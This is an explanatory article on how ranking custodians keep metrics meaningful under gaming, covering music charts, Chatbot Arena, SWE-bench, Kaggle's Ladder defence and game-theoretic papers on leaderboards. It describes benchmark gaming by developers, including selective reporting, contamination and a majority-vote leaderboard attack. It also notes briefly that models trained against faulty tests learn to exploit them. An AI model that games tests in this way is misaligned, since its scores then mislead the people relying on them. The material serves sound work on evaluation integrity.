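# How ranking bodies keep a metric meaningful when contestants game it, and what this means for AI benchmarks

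## What a ranking's custodian does, and how rankings are gamed

A ranking orders competitors by a count or score. Music charts rank records, citation indexes rank journals, sports federations rank players and teams, and AI leaderboards rank models such as those behind ChatGPT. In each field, a higher place brings money or standing, so competitors study what the ranking counts and adapt to it.

Contestants sometimes rise in a ranking without getting any better. The website Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by votes from members of the public, who put a question to two models and choose the answer they prefer. According to a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which Reiter discusses in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, large AI companies entered many variants of a model and published only the best result. Because votes are noisy, one of many equally good variants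 will do better than it deserves by luck, and publishing only that result moves the company up the ranking.

A ranking's custodian is the body that decides what the ranking counts, compiles and publishes it, and can change its rules. A contestant is whoever the custodian ranks, such as an artist and their label, a journal, a player or team, or an AI developer and its model. Gaming means raising one's place without a matching gain in the quality the ranking is meant to measure. This definition leaves out intent because a custodian can rarely prove it. A developer who accidentally trained a model on test answers from the web gains the same undeserved points as one who did so deliberately.

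### What the custodian controls

A custodian has five things to work with:

1. What counts. The compiler of a music chart decides whether a stream counts as well as a sale, and a sports federation decides which matches it will rate.
2. The formula that turns counts into places. It fixes how many streams equal one sale, or how many points a chess player gains by beating a stronger opponent.
3. Who may enter, and how often. A limit on variants, or a rule that every result goes public, would have made the Chatbot Arena tactic much less useful.
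4. Checks and penalties. The custodian can inspect the records behind a count, strike out what looks false and punish the contestant. A citation index, for instance, can withhold a journal's impact factor, a figure for how often other articles cite the journal's recent ones.
5. When to revise the measure or retire it. New questions or a new formula can shut out a trick, at the price of a version break: nobody can compare the new scores directly with the old ones.

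The choice of what to count also determines which tricks work. Contestants can game a sales chart by buying in bulk, or a streaming chart by automating listening. A custodian can only penalize the tricks it detects, and some are far easier to detect than others.

### Four ways to rise without improving

The crudest way to game a ranking is to feed it false data. For example, some people use software to play a song that nobody hears, and some police officers put off recording a burglary until they have solved it, which raises their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. A custodian can catch this by checking the count against an independent record, but there usually isn't one for complaints that the police never wrote down.

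Bought inputs are harder to deal with because they are real. A label that pays for copies of its own record produces actual sales with receipts, and an editor who pressures authors to cite the journal gets genuine citations in published articles. Each entry would pass an audit, so the custodian has to infer the motive from patterns, and an honest promotional campaign may leave much the same pattern.

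A contestant can also game a ranking without falsifying any results, by choosing which ones count towards it. A player can protect a rating by skipping events that suit them badly. A developer can try several versions of a model, or several tests, and publish only the best result, a practice called selective reporting. The gain can be large. If ten variants are equally good and their scores are normally distributed, the best score will be on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the variants' true level. Readers can't detect this from the published score alone, because the evidence is in the results that were never published.

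Contestants can also game a ranking by preparing for the particular test. Around 1970, in Texarkana in the United States, private contractors taught struggling pupils for a fee that depended on gains in test scores, and they taught the answers to items on the final test. The contractors replied that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal. Most observers thought this scandalous, but they kept arguing about whether tutoring on similar items from other tests was acceptable. Practice often does improve the skill being tested, so the way to tell useful preparation from gaming is to test whether the gain carries over to fresh questions of the same kind.

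Honest error, unlike gaming, is a fault in the custodian's own measurement, such as a wrong answer key or a shop whose sales never reach the chart. It misplaces contestants who did nothing to cause it. The remedy is to fix the fault and recompute the ranking, and there is nobody to punish. If a contestant finds the error and exploits it, the custodian has gaming to deal with as well.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

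Two sayings from the 1970s come up whenever people discuss this, usually in a stronger form than their authors gave them.

Around 1970, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, estimated how much money people in Britain would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. He found the relationship fairly stable for both a narrow and a broad measure of money. The Bank preferred the broad measure, and used his work as one argument for lifting direct limits on bank lending. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money but held for narrow money. He saw a similar pattern in most developed countries, where the relationship that broke down most clearly was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen.

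Goodhart turned this into a joke at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, saying that any regularity statisticians have observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called it a throwaway line based on limited observation.

The law describes a fairly specific tendency. According to Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, it applies to regularities that were real but depended on the institutions in force when the data were collected. It doesn't require cheating. British banks, freed from the old limits, competed for deposits by offering better interest rates, and broad money swelled. The British case is hard to interpret, though, because the Bank changed the rules for lending at about the same time as it came to rely on the measure, and Goodhart himself puts much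 of the blame on the change of rules. We also can't tell from the law how fast a regularity will collapse, or whether a custodian could slow the collapse.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on audit in British universities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), like many other works, attributes her sentence to Goodhart. Her version omits Goodhart's "tend", so taken literally it means a custodian can do nothing to keep a targeted measure good. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) adds that several distinct failures share the name.

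Goodhart also said, though people quote this much less, that authorities that have set a target want to show they met it and may ignore manipulation they notice. A custodian with a popular ranking to protect has a similar temptation.

Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, says that the more a society relies on a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the statistic, and the more the statistic distorts the activity it tracks. The second claim goes beyond Goodhart's law. Campbell's evidence included American police forces under pressure over clearance rates, where a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. These deals made the clearance rates inaccurate and the outcomes less just.

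Campbell offered his law for the United States and admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal. He also thought some numbers were more vulnerable than others. He noted that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote counts because jobs and money depended on the votes, even though elections had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He considered school tests quite good indicators as long as teachers taught normally. He wanted researchers to study institutions whose statistics seemed to resist distortion, and to study how corruption comes to light, as it did in Texarkana when an outside evaluator found the problem.

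### How a coding benchmark grades one task

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A leaderboard is a published ranking of models by benchmark scores or users' votes. SWE-bench, one of the best-known coding benchmarks, has 2,294 tasks drawn from 12 public Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report issues. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 code changes from these projects and kept those that resolved a reported issue and made at least one test go from failing to passing.

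OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a good example from SymPy, a library for algebra. A user reported that a function called kernS crashed when given the expression (2*x)/(x-1), because the code used a variable before giving it a value. The grading goes like this:

1. The harness, the software that gives a model its tasks, runs its work and grades it, hands over the bug report and the project's code as it stood before the repair. On average a project in SWE-bench has about 3,000 files, leaving tests aside.
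2. The model finds the fault and writes a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change.
3. The harness applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of them failed before the human programmer's repair and passed after it. For this task, such a test calls kernS on the same expression and checks the answer. Others passed both before and after, and show whether the patch has broken something else.
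4. The patch succeeds only if every test in both groups passes. A partial repair earns nothing. The model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

The best model in the 2023 paper scored 1.96%. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human programmers screened. By early 2026 the top score on it was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, happens before the model starts the task. SymPy and the human repair are both public, so both may be in the training data. The tests are "unseen" only in that the harness doesn't show them during the task. This is a much weaker safeguard than a hidden test set, where the custodian withholds the questions from contestants altogether. Jimenez and colleagues compared results on tasks from before and after the start of 2023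 and found little difference for most models. That was mildly reassuring, but the models solved fewer than one task in twenty, so contamination could not have accounted for many successes. A year later, OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text had probably already been exposed to the tasks.

A developer can overfit a model to a benchmark by running the benchmark, adjusting the model, rerunning the benchmark and keeping whatever raised the score. No test question needs to enter the training data; as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains, the information leaks in through the developer's choices. The model is overfitted if it improves on these 12 projects but not on fresh bugs elsewhere.

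The harness can fail a correct patch if it makes an error when setting up the project or running the tests. Even a harness that works properly can affect scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, another coding benchmark, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. The top models are often separated by less. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the part of the harness that supplies a model's tools and instructions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changes results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Vats and Golev's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks from a related benchmark and found smaller differences, of 0 to 8 points. If a developer tries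 several scaffolds and reports only the best result, that is another form of selective reporting.

Finally, the tests may be faulty. One SWE-bench task required the exact wording of a warning that the bug report never mentioned, and *SWE-Bench+* (2024) found tests that passed incomplete fixes. Both faults are unintentional, but training a model against the tests can teach it to exploit them.

### The right order and the right score

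People who call a ranking meaningful may mean that it puts the contestants in the right order, or that its scores show what each contestant can do. In the second sense, a model that scores 80% on SWE-bench would fix about four in five bugs of that kind.

A little algebra shows how these come apart. Write a contestant's published score as *s* = *q* + *b* + *g*, where *q* is the score it would get on a fair test, *b* is an error that affects all contestants alike, and *g* is what it gained by gaming. Subtract contestant B's score from contestant A's:

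*s*(A) − *s*(B) = [*q*(A) − *q*(B)] + [*g*(A) − *g*(B)]

The shared error drops out, and so does gaming if everyone gained the same amount from it. The order is wrong only if B's extra gain from gaming exceeds A's real lead, which is much easier when the leaders are two points apart than when they are thirty apart. The scores themselves are right only if *b* and *g* are both small or happen to cancel.

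This pattern has appeared with ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. When researchers rebuilt its test set by following the original recipe, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking held. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better far more securely than claims about how often a model will err. They list three conditions that are together sufficient for reading a test score as an estimate of performance on new cases: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent random draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. Contamination violates the first condition, and repeated tuning weakens the test data's independence from the model.

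*K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on scientists' requests, has a nice example from a different source of error. Three AI models served as judges of 1,602 runs and put them in nearly the same order, with a coefficient of agreement of 0.955 out of 1. But how many of the nine contestants had reached level 8 on the grading scale? Two judges' scores put the number at two, and the third's put it at none. (Agreement on the order isn't proof that the order is right, either. Three judges may share a taste.)

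Both meanings also depend on construct validity, the degree to which the test measures the quality people care about. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 papers, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading when construct validity is low. Twelve Python projects cover only a small part of software engineering, however accurately the harness grades the results.

If a benchmark's scores are all too high or too low, how much that matters depends on how they are used. Someone choosing between two coding models can still compare them if both scores are ten points too high. But OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests of whether its models had reached a risk threshold for acting autonomously. That use requires an accurate score, whichever model is ahead. The same model, GPT-4o, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the screened subset, which had fewer flawed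 problems but was also somewhat easier.

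## What theory says about a ranking whose contestants adapt to it

As contestants see their scores and respond to them, the gaming term *g* in the equation above grows. Theorists have asked how large it can get and which rules keep it small. The answers depend heavily on how much data each score is based on, because several of the best tricks exploit chance variation in the scores.

### Turning wins and losses into a rating

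The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess, gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. (The world federations for chess and football, FIDE and FIFA, both use versions of it.) If A's rating is *R*(A) and B's is *R*(B), A's expected score is

*E*(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A)) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. After the game the custodian compares A's actual score, *S*(A), with the expected one:

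new *R*(A) = *R*(A) + *K* × (*S*(A) − *E*(A))

The constant *K* sets how much one game changes the ratings. Suppose A has 1600 points, B has 1500 and *K* is 20. A's expected score is 0.64. If A wins, A gains 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 points and B loses 7.2. If A loses, A drops 12.8 points and B gains 12.8.

A player with an accurate rating gains nothing on average from any game, because the small rewards for beating weak opponents exactly offset the large penalties for losing to them. Picking easy opponents therefore raises that player's rating on average only when the opponents are overrated.

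The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, uses the same curve in different notation. Each contestant has a strength θ, and

Pr(A beats B) = exp(θ(A)) / (exp(θ(A)) + exp(θ(B)))

Multiplying θ by about 174 converts it to Elo points. In practice, the methods differ in how they compute ratings. Elo updates them after each game, which suits players whose strength changes. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results at once to find the strengths that make them most probable, which suits AI models that stay the same from one vote to the next. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses this fit to rank models.

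The leading models there are very close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the top model a win rate of only 58% against the model in 20th place. That is a gap of 56 Elo points, or about three points per place. A rating based on 1,200 votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 10 points, so luck alone can easily move a model by several places.

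### Picking the best of several variants

How much a developer gains from selective reporting depends on how many variants it tries. Suppose they all have a true rating of 1500, and the developer measures each with a standard error of 10 points. For normally distributed errors, the expected excess of the best variant is as follows:

| Equal variants tried | Expected excess of the best score, in points |
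|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 25.1 |

The first few extra variants cause most of the inflation. When the number of variants, *k*, is large, the inflation is roughly the standard error times the square root of 2 log *k*. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes or questions, *n*, so the inflation is roughly proportional to √(log *k* / *n*), and quadrupling *n* halves it.

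A fresh measurement removes the bias completely. The developer chose the variant because its old error was high, but the new error is independent of that choice, so the new rating averages 1500. The custodian must discard the old votes, because pooling them with an equal number of new ones would leave half the bias.

Now suppose the variants really differ, with true ratings that vary around 1500 with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the noise. The measured ratings then spread more widely, and the highest of ten averages about 1522. Half of that 22-point lead is luck and vanishes on remeasurement. The other half is real, because the developer found a better variant, which is ordinary product development. A custodian that deducted all 22 points would penalize the real improvement along with the luck.

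Arena lets developers privately test unreleased variants. Hays and colleagues point out that noise in those tests can't help a developer as long as the public rating uses only new votes. The AI company Cohere goes further and recommends prohibiting developers from retracting a submitted model, so that the public sees every attempt.

Even when every entry is public, a developer can gain by entering the same model twice. It has two chances to get lucky, and customers and journalists mostly look at its best result. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters ten copies, its chance rises to 10/19, or 53%. Copies also shift the other models' ratings a little by taking part in votes against them, but Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, the lottery-ticket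 effect outweighs this shift for any model with a real but uncertain chance of coming first.

They also ran simulations using Arena's published ratings from January 2026 as the true strengths. Some models rose seven places or more with a single copy. The gains were larger in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had 30 votes or fewer.

Under their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, each developer ranks its own models. The custodian then caps each model's rating at the lowest rating among the models its developer placed above it. Suppose two identical copies of a model are rated 1512 and 1494. The developer's top rating is 1512 if it ranked the first copy higher, but 1494 if it ranked the second higher, because the first copy is then capped at 1494. The developer can't know beforehand which copy will get the higher rating, so submitting a second copy doesn't raise its top rating on average.

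The scheme works less well when a developer cares about several rankings at once. A developer with a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one may want to win the table for open models. If it honestly ranks the closed model first, the open one could be capped when the closed one has an unlucky run. Hays and colleagues propose applying the cap separately within each table, or only where the votes can't yet separate two models.

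### How scores wear out a hidden test set

Contestants can adapt even to a hidden test set, because each score they receive gives them a little information about the answers.

The classic setting is Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants submit a list of predicted answers, and a public leaderboard shows how well they did on part of the test set. If a contestant fixed all *k* submissions in advance, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that any of the *k* scores misses its true value by more than ε would be at most 2*k* × exp(−2ε²*n*), where *n* is the number of questions. Solving for ε gives √(log *k* / *n*) again. The guarantee fails once contestants use earlier scores to design later submissions.

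Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how badly it can fail. Take a test with yes-or-no answers and a contestant who knows nothing about the subject:

1. The contestant submits many lists of random answers.
2. The leaderboard returns a score for each, all close to 50%.
3. The contestant throws away every list that scored below 50%.
4. For each question, the contestant takes a majority vote of the lists that remain, and submits the result.

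Every surviving list is right slightly more often than wrong, so a majority vote over hundreds of these lists adds up their small advantages. The inflation grows like √(*k* / *n*), without the logarithm.

With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, keeping the luckiest list gives a score of about 52.6%, while the majority vote gives about 61%. To gain ten points, a contestant would need more than 10^34 lists by luck alone, but only about 800 with the vote. The contestant still scores 50% on fresh questions.

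This exact attack needs questions with few possible answers. It would fail on SWE-bench, where a random patch almost never passes. But a developer who tunes a model by rerunning a benchmark is also combining feedback across submissions, and the attack shows how much this could inflate a score in the worst case.

In 2015, Kaggle defended its rankings mainly by limiting how often contestants could submit and by keeping a separate part of the test set for the final ranking. That protects the final ranking but leaves the public leaderboard exposed during the competition. Coarser rounding of the scores would also help, but Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is much too fine. The rounding would have to be coarser than about 1/√*n* for *n* questions, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 questions.

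### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's answer is to publish a new score only when it is clearly better than the contestant's last one. The Ladder works like this:

1. The custodian picks a step size η, say 1 percentage point.
2. A contestant submits, and the custodian computes the error rate on the hidden test set.
3. If the error rate is more than η below the contestant's published best, the custodian publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
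4. Otherwise the custodian publishes the old figure again.

Here is a run with a step of 1 point:

| Submission | Actual error rate | Published error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | 20% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 20% |
| 3 | 20.9% | 20% |
| 4 | 18.4% | 18% |
| 5 | 17.2% | 18% |

The contestant gets the same reply to submissions 2 and 3, even though submission 2 was better than submission 1 and submission 3 was worse. The majority-vote attack depends on the contestant being able to tell such cases apart.

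The proof works by counting. With a step of 1 point, the published figure can fall at most about 100 times, however many submissions there are. A full record of what the contestant has learned is therefore short: it only has to list when the figure fell and to what. A short record means few possible histories, and so a limited number of submissions that the contestant could ever be led to make. Blum and Hardt apply Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once. The chance that the published best is wrong by more than ε + η after *k* submissions is at most

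exp(−2ε²*n* + (1/η + 2) × log(4*k*/η) + 1)

A smaller step makes the published figure finer but allows more histories. The best compromise sets η near the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, which gives an error of the same order. The number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm, so a contestant who submits a thousand times as often gains very little. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than √(log *k* / *n*). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrows the gap between this limit and what is achievable, using a randomized version whose error shrinks like 1/*n*^0.4 instead of 1/*n*^(1/3). It also shows that any further improvement would be progress on a more general problem in statistics that had been unsolved for years.

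The Ladder's guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, and ignoring constants, its bound is about 16 percentage points, compared with 50 for the ordinary leaderboard. That is an improvement, but a 16-point bound is too loose to help a custodian whose leaders are two points apart.

The experiments are more encouraging. Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets the required improvement from the data, using the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. Under a majority-vote attack strengthened against the Ladder, its published scores stayed within the range that luck would produce, while the ordinary leaderboard's scores drifted far from the true ones.

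Blum and Hardt then replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The Ladder's ranking was nearly identical to Kaggle's, and the few swaps in the top ten were not statistically significant, so the Ladder did little harm to honest contestants. The replay is weaker evidence that the Ladder prevents overfitting, because there was little overfitting in that competition. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because contestants who use the leaderboard only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. Tests on fresh questions are needed to find out whether developers of AI models behave that way.

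The Ladder also assumes that the custodian knows which contestant holds each account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds, so ten accounts require ten times as many questions. Blum and Hardt offer a stricter version that keeps one ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each contestant, which makes extra accounts pointless. No version helps if the answers have leaked into a model's training data.

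### When the custodian moves first

The contestants discussed so far could use only luck and feedback. AI developers can also train for the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models this as a game in which the custodian first sets the rules and the developers then decide how much to invest in that benchmark.

Each model has a true quality θ, which the developers know and the custodian doesn't. A developer chooses an amount of benchmark-specific training *e*, and the model's score rises with both θ and *e*. The developer's payoff is the reward for the model's place in the ranking minus the cost of the training. The custodian wants to rank the models by true quality.

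A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer can gain by changing its own choice alone. Chen and colleagues first prove that if the game has such an equilibrium, the ranking it produces is in the right order. They assume that better models need less effort to reach a given score, and that this advantage is at least as large at high scores as at low ones. So whenever a weaker developer would find it worth the effort to take a stronger one's place, the stronger one would find it worth the effort to keep it.

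They then show that an equilibrium often doesn't exist. The developer in last place gains nothing from training that leaves it last, so in any equilibrium it spends nothing. The developer just above it then has no challenger and spends nothing either, and so on up the table. The only possible equilibrium is therefore one where nobody trains for the benchmark. But if first place is worth 100 more than second and overtaking costs 10, the runner-up will train and take the lead. The old leader then trains a little and takes it back. If the runner-up gives up, the leader can stop spending too, and the cycle starts again.

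Chen and colleagues conclude that the main danger is an endless race rather than a stable but wrong ranking, though they don't consider developers who randomize their effort. The race is worst where a small gain in score brings a large reward, as it does at the top of a winner-takes-all ranking or around the cutoff of a top-ten list. It is also worse when models have similar scores, either because the benchmark has become easy for all of them or is still too hard for any.

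A custodian can make it harder for developers to overtake one another, though it can't control what investors will pay for first place. In tune-before-test, the protocol that Chen and colleagues analyze, the custodian gives every model the same amount of training on the benchmark's task before scoring it. Training has diminishing returns, so a developer then has to do far more extra work to gain a point. If the custodian gives the models enough training, the effort needed to overtake outweighs the reward, and the equilibrium in which nobody games the test is restored.

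They tried this with five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, on Winogrande, a test of common-sense language understanding. Without the custodian's training, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After the custodian trained every model for 3,000 steps, changing the ranking took an estimated 384,668 extra steps. That estimate comes from extending fitted curves more than a hundred times beyond the 3,000 steps shown in the experiment, so one can safely conclude little more than that it would take a great many steps.

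The remedy also has practical problems. The custodian has to train every model it ranks, which the makers of closed models would have to allow, and pay for the computing. The scores then measure how well a model does after practice, not how well it will perform as sold. The theory also assumes that scores are noiseless and that developers know one another's strength, and Chen and colleagues call the method imperfect.

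Their model treats all training for the benchmark as wasted. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) instead assumes that investment makes models better at real skills, such as mathematics or coding, and examines which skills developers choose. Each developer maximizes its average chance of beating its rivals, weighted by category, minus its costs. If one developer is four times as productive in mathematics and its rival four times as productive in coding, both may specialize. But in another of the paper's examples, two developers with very different technology end up with almost identical profiles, both heavily tilted towards the category that carries 65% of the weight.

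So a custodian's weights can steer what developers build even when nobody games the ranking, which is the second half of Campbell's law. Raman and colleagues also looked at data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models. Developers improved most in the categories where they lagged, though they kept their particular strengths. The top models also moved closer together, which makes a custodian's job harder because gaming easily reverses a small lead.

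### Tasks as voters

Many benchmarks combine dozens of tests into one ranking. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an election in which each test is a voter who ranks the models. Training a model on one of the tests is like bribing a voter to move a candidate to the top of the ballot. A theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite implies that, with three or more candidates, no reasonable voting rule is immune to manipulation, so the remaining hope is that manipulation is hard to work out.

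Gordienko and colleagues prove that finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under two ranking rules, the Borda count and mean win rate. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem efficiently, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The Borda count gives a model points on each test according to how many other models it beats. Mean win rate averages the share of rivals a model beats on each test, and produces the same ranking as the Borda count when there are no ties.

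NP-hardness gives a custodian little protection, because it describes the worst case as the number of tests grows without limit, and real benchmarks are small. A benchmark with 24 tests has fewer than 17 million possible subsets, which a computer can try one by one, and Gordienko and colleagues solved every real case they looked at with standard software. A cheat can also settle for a nearly optimal plan. If every test costs the same to train on, a fast method finds a plan that uses at most one and a half times the minimum number of tests, plus one. A developer with money to spend can train on every test instead of choosing among them.

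More usefully, they counted how many tests a developer would have to train on to reach first place. They did this for 22 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table gives the number for the median model.

| Rule for combining tests | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
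| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Plain averages are vulnerable to gaming because a few large gains can outweigh everything else. Suppose a model trails the leader by an average of 2 points over 57 subjects, or 114 points in total. If it scores 40% in two of the subjects, raising those scores to 100% would add 120 points and put it in first place. Mean win rate limits this because beating a rival by 60 points on a subject counts no more than beating it by one.

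Models near the top are a greater worry than the median model, however, because they have the most to gain. On MMLU, two of the 21 models behind the leader could take first place under plain averages by training on five subjects or fewer. Under mean win rate, none could. These figures assume that training on a subject brings a perfect score there and changes nothing elsewhere. Real training would often achieve less, so models would probably need to train on more subjects.

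A serious drawback of mean win rate is that it depends on which other models are in the table, so adding or removing one model can swap the order of two others. Partly for this reason, HELM, a Stanford project that had used mean win rate, chose average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025. Mean win rate is the rule that best resists training on the tests, but contestants can exploit it by entering extra models, so a custodian that adopts it also needs to limit entries.

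### How often, and at what cost

These results all rest on assumptions about how contestants behave. Blum and Hardt prove what a determined attacker could do, but they found hardly any such attacks in the one real competition they examined. Hays and colleagues calculate what a developer would gain from entering copies, but not how many developers do so. A custodian therefore can't learn from theory alone how many of its contestants are cheating.

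The effort that training takes is just as uncertain. Chen and colleagues estimate how much training a custodian would need to give every model to stop the race, but they assume that a higher place is worth 1,000 units of effort, a figure chosen for illustration. Gordienko and colleagues assume that every test takes the same effort to train on. None of the formal models includes penalties, so they can't show whether a small risk of public disgrace deters developers better than a clever scoring rule.

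A custodian needs these numbers because defences also burden honest contestants. The Ladder withholds credit for small but real improvements, and tune-before-test takes computing time for every model. If gaming is rare, such rules may do more harm than good. Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* gives one reason not to assume the worst. It argues that because developers have chased leaderboards for decades, anyone who accepts that AI has really progressed must also accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked.

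## Case histories: music charts

For decades, compilers of music charts have dealt with contestants who try to game the rankings. Much of this work is public, because labels have to know the rules to follow them. The American magazine Billboard runs two of the best-known charts: the Hot 100, which ranks songs by sales, streams and radio play, and the Billboard 200, which ranks albums.

### From shops' reports to till data

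Until 1991, Billboard built its album chart from a sample of record shops, which it contacted by telephone, fax or messenger. Staff at each shop ranked the best-selling records but gave no sales figures. If a shop sold 300 copies of one album, 22 of a second and 20 of a third, its report showed only their order. If a clerk swapped the last two, by mistake or as a favour to a label's sales rep, or put an album that nobody had bought at the top, Billboard had no record to check the report against. Ranks can make a table harder to game, as mean win rate does for benchmarks, but only if somebody has measured the scores behind them.

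In 1991 Billboard began to use data from SoundScan, a company that collected barcode scans from shops' tills. The album chart switched in May and the Hot 100 in November. A label could no longer rise by persuading a clerk to fill in a form differently, because somebody now had to scan a record. (A friendly clerk could still scan the same one twice.)

Chart-watchers usually name country, rap and heavy metal as the main winners from the switch. In June 1991 the rap group N.W.A had the top US album with little help from radio. People's buying habits can't have changed much in a week, so a sudden jump in a genre's positions mostly measures how wrong the old reports were. It doesn't show why they were wrong, because bribed clerks, clerks who looked down on country music and a sample with too few suburban shops would all produce the same jump.

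Later gains are even harder to interpret. *When Market Information Constitutes Fields* (2000), a case study of the Billboard chart, argues that new ways of presenting market information can abruptly change how participants understand their field. A label that saw the new figures might well have put more money into country music, and the genre would then have kept rising for reasons unrelated to the old chart's errors.

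Better data also changed what labels tried to do. WNYC's *Commerce Vs. Consumption* (2014) calls the SoundScan chart far more accurate than its predecessor, but adds that accurate data made it easier for an album to enter at number one, which drew attention to the first week. Over the SoundScan chart's first 23 years, hundreds of albums entered at the top and faded quickly. A label can influence one week's sales much more than a year's, and most of the tricks Billboard has since had to deal with are ways to increase first-week sales.

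Labels also had reasons to keep songs off the chart. For most of the 1990s, a song could enter the Hot 100 only if the label sold it as a single, and labels often held back the single of a radio hit so that fans would buy the album. Some of the most popular songs in the country therefore never appeared on the chart, even though nobody had inflated a count. Billboard dropped the requirement in December 1998.

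In the 1970s, Britain's chart compilers relied on handwritten sales diaries from a few hundred shops, and record labels found out which shops these were. In a practice known as chart hyping, labels sent people to buy their records there, or gave the staff free records in return for invented diary entries. The small sample made this inexpensive, because if one shop in twenty reports its sales, each copy bought in a reporting shop counts as twenty. A television investigation exposed the practice in 1980, and in 1983 the polling company Gallup took over the chart and began to replace the diaries with electronic terminals. Terminals make it harder to invent a sale, but they don't stop hired buyers, whose purchases are real. Collecting data from more shops reduces the effect of those purchases, because each copy counts for less.

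### Albums sold with hoodies and tickets

As listeners moved to streaming in the 2010s, album sales fell and each sale made more difference to the ranking. Artists began to bundle albums with concert tickets or clothing. Stereogum's *Billboard Announces New Rules For Merchandise/Album Bundles* reports that Travis Scott's *Astroworld* returned to number one almost four months after its release, mostly because he sold downloads of it with new merchandise. It also attributes Céline Dion's number one in November 2019, her first in 17 years, largely to copies bundled with tickets.

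Billboard at first dealt with excesses case by case. In 2019 DJ Khaled sold an album with energy drinks, and Billboard disqualified those sales because it suspected that his corporate partners had encouraged people to buy in bulk. First place went to Tyler, the Creator, who had bundled his album with merchandise, including mock political yard signs. Music Business Worldwide's *Billboard scraps merch & ticket bundling in chart rules overhaul* mentions a report that Khaled was planning a lawsuit. His grievance was understandable, since Billboard had accepted one bundle and rejected another based on a suspicion about motive.

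General conditions followed on 3 January 2020:

- The store had to sell every item in a bundle separately as well, on the same website and at the same time.
- The bundle had to cost at least $3.49 more than the merchandise alone, $3.49 being the lowest price at which an album counted. A store that sold a hoodie with an album for $40 therefore had to offer the hoodie by itself for $36.51 or less.
- Only the artist's official web store could sell merchandise bundles.

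Billboard did not change its rules for ticket bundles. After paying for the ticket, the buyer received an offer to redeem the album, and only redeemed copies counted.

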